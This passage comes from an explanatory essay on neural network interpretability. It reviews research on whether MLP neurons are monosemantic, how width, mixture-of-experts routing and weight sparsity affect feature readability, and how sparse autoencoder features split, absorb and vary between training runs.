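To compare the two, they needed a single input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron's activation, σ(g)·u, depends on two weighted sums. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly

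g·u = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

The first square dominates when the activation is strongly positive, and the second when it is strongly negative. Each sign therefore has its own input direction, found by adding or subtracting the two rows of weights. The output direction is the neuron's column of W₂, with its sign reversed for negative activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance. In most of the 13 transcoders they examined, the neuron features formed a separate cluster rather than the end of a continuous range.

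In the late layers of four Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the transcoders' features, but they were active so often that they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. They were rare in the first half of Gemma 3 4B's layers.

The transcoders' other features are less likely to recur between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start, and counted the features that appeared in both. With about 262,000 features, some 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred. That is only slightly more than the 20,480 neuron features the layer could supply, counting each sign of each neuron separately, even though the transcoder had about fifty times that many features.

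They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so comparing two Jacobians shows whether two functions respond to small changes in the same way. The similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone produced the same figure, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, many of these other features had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

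This is good evidence that neurons are more than arbitrary directions. Two transcoders with different random initializations can both learn a neuron's direction only if the MLP block's computation gives that direction some special role.

If a model trained to imitate an MLP block copies some of the block's neurons, that is only weak evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The block is made up of its neurons, so copying one is an efficient way to imitate part of the block, whatever that neuron responds to. A neuron that responded to cats, cars and legal citations would contribute to the output in the same way as a neuron for French, so a good imitation would have to reproduce it too.

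The neuron features matter in at least one previously studied task, addition. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in transcoders for that model, and ablating those features' contributions reduced accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Where learned features do better

Sparse probes can make neurons look better than they are. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with eight transcoders on 113 classification tasks and found that neurons did at least as well in every model. The exceptions were tasks that required detecting a particular pair of words, so the researchers added 1,500 such pairs.

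The best neurons still scored 0.988 on average, where 1 means every example with the pair ranks above every example without it. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that most activated each chosen neuron, almost none of it contained the pair, compared with 75.6% of the text for the transcoder features.

Both results can be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to furniture. A sentence about a coffee table will activate it more than nearly everything else in a random sample, but sentences about wardrobes and sofas will activate it most. The neuron the probe found helps detect "coffee table", but the model may have no neuron specifically for that phrase. A long list of learned features can include rare combinations like this one, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents them.

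Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easy it is to recognise the examples that activate a given unit. Neurons did about as well as a transcoder's learned features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so part of the transcoder's advantage may come from leaving out the neuron's weaker and more varied responses.

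When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer and none devoted to the colour. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons each and responded more selectively to "red". One neuron's activations formed a separate cluster when the "red" feature was also active. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a transcoder can separate their meanings.

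### Whether most neurons have one main job

Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but he now believes that he and his co-authors misread that neuron. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

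The estimate depends on how strong an activation must be to count and how different two jobs must be to count as separate. Cammarata admits both points and describes his essay as a working hypothesis. In his example of a neuron for the *Titanic*, weaker activations include stories about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. These could count as peripheral parts of one job or as several related jobs.

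He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new responses that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, and this history is a better explanation than random collision for why the responses share a neuron. But after several steps, a new response can be very different from the first, so anyone predicting the neuron's next activation still needs to know about the letters, the abbreviation and the phrase.

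The cat-and-car neuron raises a similar problem. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a fair test of this explanation would use V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. If those also activate the neuron strongly, "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars".

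Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one in words. They then tested whether each description was good enough for another model to use in three tasks.

In the first task, the model had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This test can be lenient if the passages come from a neuron's strongest activations. Even for the invented French unit, the label "French" would give the right answer for all 20 of the strongest inputs and about 95% of random ones.

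The other model also had to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and put the simulated activations in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is harder to achieve with a vague label, because the simulated activations have to be useful to the rest of the network. However, the result applies only to strong activations.

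The model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This shows how well the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly but, as with images optimized to excite a unit, reveals little about its weaker activations.

Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less, because neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They found that most neurons have a single role or one role that is far more important than the rest, but they also say that some are genuinely polysemantic.

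Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. A neuron's contribution is always a multiple of its column of W₂, so two very different inputs can produce the same contribution. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely both in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though its output has the single function of promoting "John".

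In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still respond to inputs that have little in common. The finding therefore supports the claim that neurons have one meaning, but only if "meaning" refers to their effect on the output.

In the same research, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually even though no small group stored the whole fact.

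*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports mixed practical results. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Doubts about the wider conclusions

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues rest on. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The labels of units in BERT changed when the researchers switched from Quora questions to Wikipedia, so this is a reasonable request. It matters most to people who want to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

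*Media Monitor* also reports three responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with an estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function, since knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of understanding how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

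Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that overlap in every part of the network would cause too much interference, and that the stream has the greater need for compression. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 112 neurons for each coordinate of the stream, so most of their output directions have to overlap. On this view, many of the results about neurons are compatible with superposition, because a neuron can have a clear meaning even though features overlap in the stream it reads from. The argument applies to networks at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress its features anywhere.

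## What happens when the width is changed

Because designers choose a layer's width, researchers can change it, retrain the network and check whether more units match features. If widening a layer reliably gave every feature its own unit, there would be reason to expect a match in very wide layers, and the argument from width would hold only for narrow ones.

The same experiment works on the usual remedy for unclear units, because somebody also chooses how many entries a sparse autoencoder has.

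### More neurons for 512 known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the width of a network whose features they knew. Each input starts as a list f of 512 features. Each feature is zero 63 times out of 64 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight are active at once. A fixed random matrix P squeezes the list into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original list:

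x = Pf

h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

y = W₂h

The toy model that produced the pentagon had a linear hidden layer. Here the hidden units are ReLU neurons, and their number can vary while the inputs and features stay the same.

Jermyn and colleagues measured how monosemantic a neuron was by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 features. They called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. This is a strict standard, because the neuron's responses to the other 511 features can add up to at most about a thousandth of its response to the main one.

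They first kept the width at 1,024 neurons and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The networks all reached the same loss, but with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate in this comparison, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Every network had two neurons per feature, so a match was possible at this width, but the learning rate determined how close training came to it.

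Starting the biases at about −1 worked at every learning rate tested. As in the pentagon, a negative bias removes weak false readings. Even these networks kept about as many polysemantic neurons as they had inputs: 33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons pass on a rough linear copy of the input, a job that isn't specific to any one feature.

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the width. Adding neurons reduced the loss until there were about as many neurons as features, and made little difference after that. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature. They suspect that longer training would have raised that share in the widest layers. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses between 256 and 512 neurons, and slightly lower losses above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude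 that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

Width clearly matters here, but predicting a real layer's behavior from this result would require knowing how many features the layer has and how many are active together. Almost no monosemantic neurons were left once about 128 features, twice the network's number of inputs, were active on a typical input.

### Many neurons, few in use

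Widening an ordinary layer adds a lot of computation because every neuron processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by using a router to send each token to only a few of its small MLP blocks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts (2025)* argues from very small networks that, with enough experts, every feature could in principle have its own neuron, provided that few features are active at once.

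In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for this effect in full-sized language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, which use all their neurons for every token. They tested for 58 concepts, such as being a verb or being part of a fraction in a formula, using sparse probes on one to 64 neurons. For each concept, they chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it. If a probe on one neuron detects a concept almost as well as a probe on 64, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

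In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough for a probe. Probes on the dense models did worse, and the gap was widest when they used only one neuron. Herbst and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to sparse routing, because OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, which has about as many weights in total but uses seven times as many for each token. However, models with the same number of weights can have different numbers of neurons.

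| Model | Neurons in each layer | Neurons used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 11,008 | 11,008 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 114,688 | 28,672 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98,304 | 6,144 |

OLMoE's layers are six times as wide as OLMo-7B's, so its advantage could come from either width or sparsity. Comparing Mixtral with Qwen3-30B-A3B helps separate the two. Mixtral has wider layers but scored noticeably lower, and it uses a quarter of its neurons for each token while Qwen uses a sixteenth. This suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity, although the two models also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

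The probes may exaggerate the advantage of experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Suppose a text contains 1,000 verbs, the router sends 100 of them to one expert, and one of that expert's neurons detects 95. The neuron's recall is 95% within the expert but 9.5% over the whole text. The filtering can also leave a lopsided sample. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that labels every token a verb has an F1 score of 0.95. Finally, each concept's score came from the best expert, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers.

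The router's help is partly real, because an expert's neurons contribute nothing on tokens routed to other experts. A fairer test would include those tokens in the score and count the neurons' activations on them as zero.

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in mathematical formulas. But designers also choose the number of experts in advance, and a description can miss part of what an expert does. For one expert, 11 of the 20 examples shown to the language model were "i.e.", so it wrote a description about abbreviations, although the expert also completed "jungle" and "Answers".

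### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave each neuron few connections, whereas mixture-of-experts models use few neurons at a time. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At most points in the network, they also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations.

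Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes even the residual stream's own axes different from rotated ones. In the bass and treble example, a neuron that reads only the bass needs one nonzero weight. If the units it reads from are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs two, and after a random rotation of a stream with thousands of coordinates, it would need thousands. The limit therefore pushes training toward keeping each feature on a few coordinates.

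Gao and colleagues searched the models for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. At the same overall prediction error, the circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the sparse model, this took two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the model must choose the closing mark. The complete circuit, including its reads from the stream and writes to it, has 12 parts and nine connections.

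Understanding such a small circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. When the researchers looked beyond the quotation task to the full training data, only some of the circuit's parts kept a single meaning. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also served other functions.

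A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)*, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Jermyn and colleagues had also tried sparse weights, and their networks' losses rose sharply. They fixed the connections at random before training, whereas Gao and colleagues determined during training which weights to keep.

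### Whether width or sparsity does the work

Gao and colleagues varied both width and sparsity. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the larger model had fewer nonzero weights per neuron, so this second change increased width and sparsity together.

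In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) varied MLP width and activation sparsity separately in small transformers trained on records of chess games. For each property of the board on a list, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged the F1 scores. Widening the MLP layer raised the average. A layer of 8,192 neurons scored 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 entries, trained on a model with a quarter as many neurons, scored 0.45. Making activations sparser at a given width usually helped too, especially in larger models, but the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

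The score uses the best neuron for each property, so a wide layer has more chances to score well. The best of many random axes scores well for the same reason. Yang and colleagues' result would be stronger if the wide layer still scored higher when measured on a random sample of its neurons the same size as the narrow layer.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes widening the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, from 256 units to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but units in the wider layer detected many more distinct concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models (2023)* tested how well people understood individual units and found no practically relevant differences between larger and smaller networks. These findings are compatible, because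 a network can gain some excellent detectors without its units becoming clearer in general.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic report that neurons were still polysemantic in models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain why with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four inputs, A to D, are equally common and each is followed by its own token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token.

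| The neuron is on for | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 | ln 3 | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, though with squared error the two would tie at 0.5. Three such neurons would remove the problem even if only one could be on at a time, since one could stand for A, one for B and one for C, with all three off for D. Sparsity without enough width leads to sharing in this example, but the 1,024 neurons that Jermyn and colleagues trained at low learning rates shared even though the network was wide enough.

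Where neurons send their results also matters. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every expert can write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each of 768 experts a single coordinate of its own and used 38 experts for each token. A language model described each output coordinate based on some passages. The researchers then scored how much better that description fitted new passages than another coordinate's description did.

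| Model | Readability of its 768 output coordinates | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| One coordinate per expert | 0.523 | 2.417 |

All three models have 768 output coordinates, so the differences can't come from that width. Sparse routing alone gave the best predictions but the least readable coordinates. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who probed the neurons inside the experts rather than the experts' combined output. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separate coordinates, because with one coordinate per expert, each block changes only 38 of the 768 for any token, so its output is also sparse.

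### When a dictionary gets longer

The argument from width also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since the number of features in the network doesn't depend on how many entries a researcher gives the SAE. The sparsity penalty is some reason to expect an SAE's entries to be clearer than neurons, but it pushes activity down, which isn't the same as producing one feature per entry.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on one small transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs ranged from 512 entries to 131,072, which is 256 times the number of neurons.

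The clearest effect of dictionary size was feature splitting, in which several more specific entries in a larger dictionary replace a single entry in a smaller one. With 512 entries, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, three did. One responded mainly to the letters in such strings and another to the digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly, which turned out to contain ordinary text. With 16,384 entries, there were many more base64 entries.

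Each dictionary yields a different number of base64 features for the same network.

### Entries with holes in them

Splitting can be harmless, since anyone who wants a general base64 detector can combine the three entries. Feature absorption is worse. An entry for a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific entry activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* and traced the effect to the sparsity penalty.

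Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Both features are active at strength 1 whenever the word is "short". An SAE with one entry for each feature would use both entries for this word, with a total size of 2. If the "short" entry instead uses the diagonal between the two directions, it can rebuild the activations perfectly by itself with a size of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" entry stays at zero. This lowers the penalty on total size, so training tends to produce a "starts with S" entry that doesn't respond to "short".

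Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was active on 25%. The entry for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature.

The same pattern appeared in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One entry looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A second entry, which responded to variants of "short", had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing the "starts with S" direction from that second entry eliminated the effect. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

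### Looking for a canonical dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether one size is right and the others are too small or too large. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One test of completeness was to add entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding an entry whose direction resembled one already in the small SAE usually made the rebuilt activations worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Adding an entry that resembled nothing in the small SAE usually improved them. Of the entries in the 1,536-entry SAE, 657 resembled nothing in the 768-entry SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error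 fell with every doubling, up to 98,304 entries. Even the last doubling reduced it by about 6%, so no size tested seemed complete.

To test whether an SAE's entries can be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original entry out of five options 73% of the time.

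Leask and colleagues explain these compound entries with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six entries might have one for each of three colours and three shapes, so it uses two entries to represent a blue square. With nine entries, it can have one for every combination and represent a blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary for much the same reason that it favours absorption. A longer dictionary can therefore turn a property code into a local one, whichever code the network itself uses.

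The evidence against completeness is more convincing than the evidence about Einstein. The second SAE captured only 55% of the variation among the directions it decomposed. Bricken and colleagues also expect related features to have similar directions, because they should have similar effects on the model. The entries for Einstein and other scientists could therefore share a component even if the network represents Einstein as a separate feature.

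### The same dictionary trained twice

The easiest way to test uniqueness is to keep the size fixed and change only the random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and paired the entries of the resulting SAEs one to one. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

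In dictionaries of 32,768 entries for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the entries were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more copies increased the overlap only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

An entry could be easy to interpret and still not recur. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The entry paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

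These percentages depend on how researchers train the SAE. Overlap was higher after longer training. It was also higher in SAEs that penalise the total size of their entries than in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller SAEs of the first kind found overlaps above 90%. In the transcoders described earlier, most of the features that recurred matched single neurons.

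Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the entries that recur contribute most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they aren't just noise, because in a synthetic model with known features, SAEs recovered the right small subspace every time and only divided it along different axes. SAEs therefore have the same problem as the bass and treble example, although researchers adopted them partly to avoid it.

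### Dictionary sizes as resolutions

Bricken and colleagues defend SAEs by conjecturing that a dictionary of unlimited size would return a set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarises them. If so, the choice of size would be harmless, because dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same features in different amounts of detail, like maps drawn at different scales.

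The base64 entries fit this picture, since the three finer ones together seem to cover the same strings as the single coarse one. Bricken and colleagues also compared two transformers trained from different random starts. Features in one had a median correlation of 0.72 with their best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of that gap may be because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had only 512.

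The defence can account for the new entries that Leask and colleagues found in larger dictionaries, since a small-scale map also leaves out villages. Absorption does count against it, because a summary should be less specific than the full list but shouldn't have arbitrary gaps. An S detector that doesn't fire on "short" is like a map of France that leaves out Paris. Entries that combine features are a milder problem. Each street on a map belongs to one town, but a "blue square" entry belongs under both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

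If larger dictionaries approach a list of true features, then the dictionaries of SAEs with different random starts should overlap more as they grow. Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less, which is the most serious difficulty for this defence. The finding isn't yet decisive, because overlap also rises with training, and a larger dictionary may need more training to settle. A fair test would train every size until the overlap stopped rising. If the largest dictionaries still overlapped least, it would be hard to maintain that they were converging on one true list. The results from Gerasimov and colleagues would still allow a weaker defence, in which SAEs find the same regions of the activation space but divide them into entries differently.

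Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. That size, like the tuned width of a network, isn't a count of the features.
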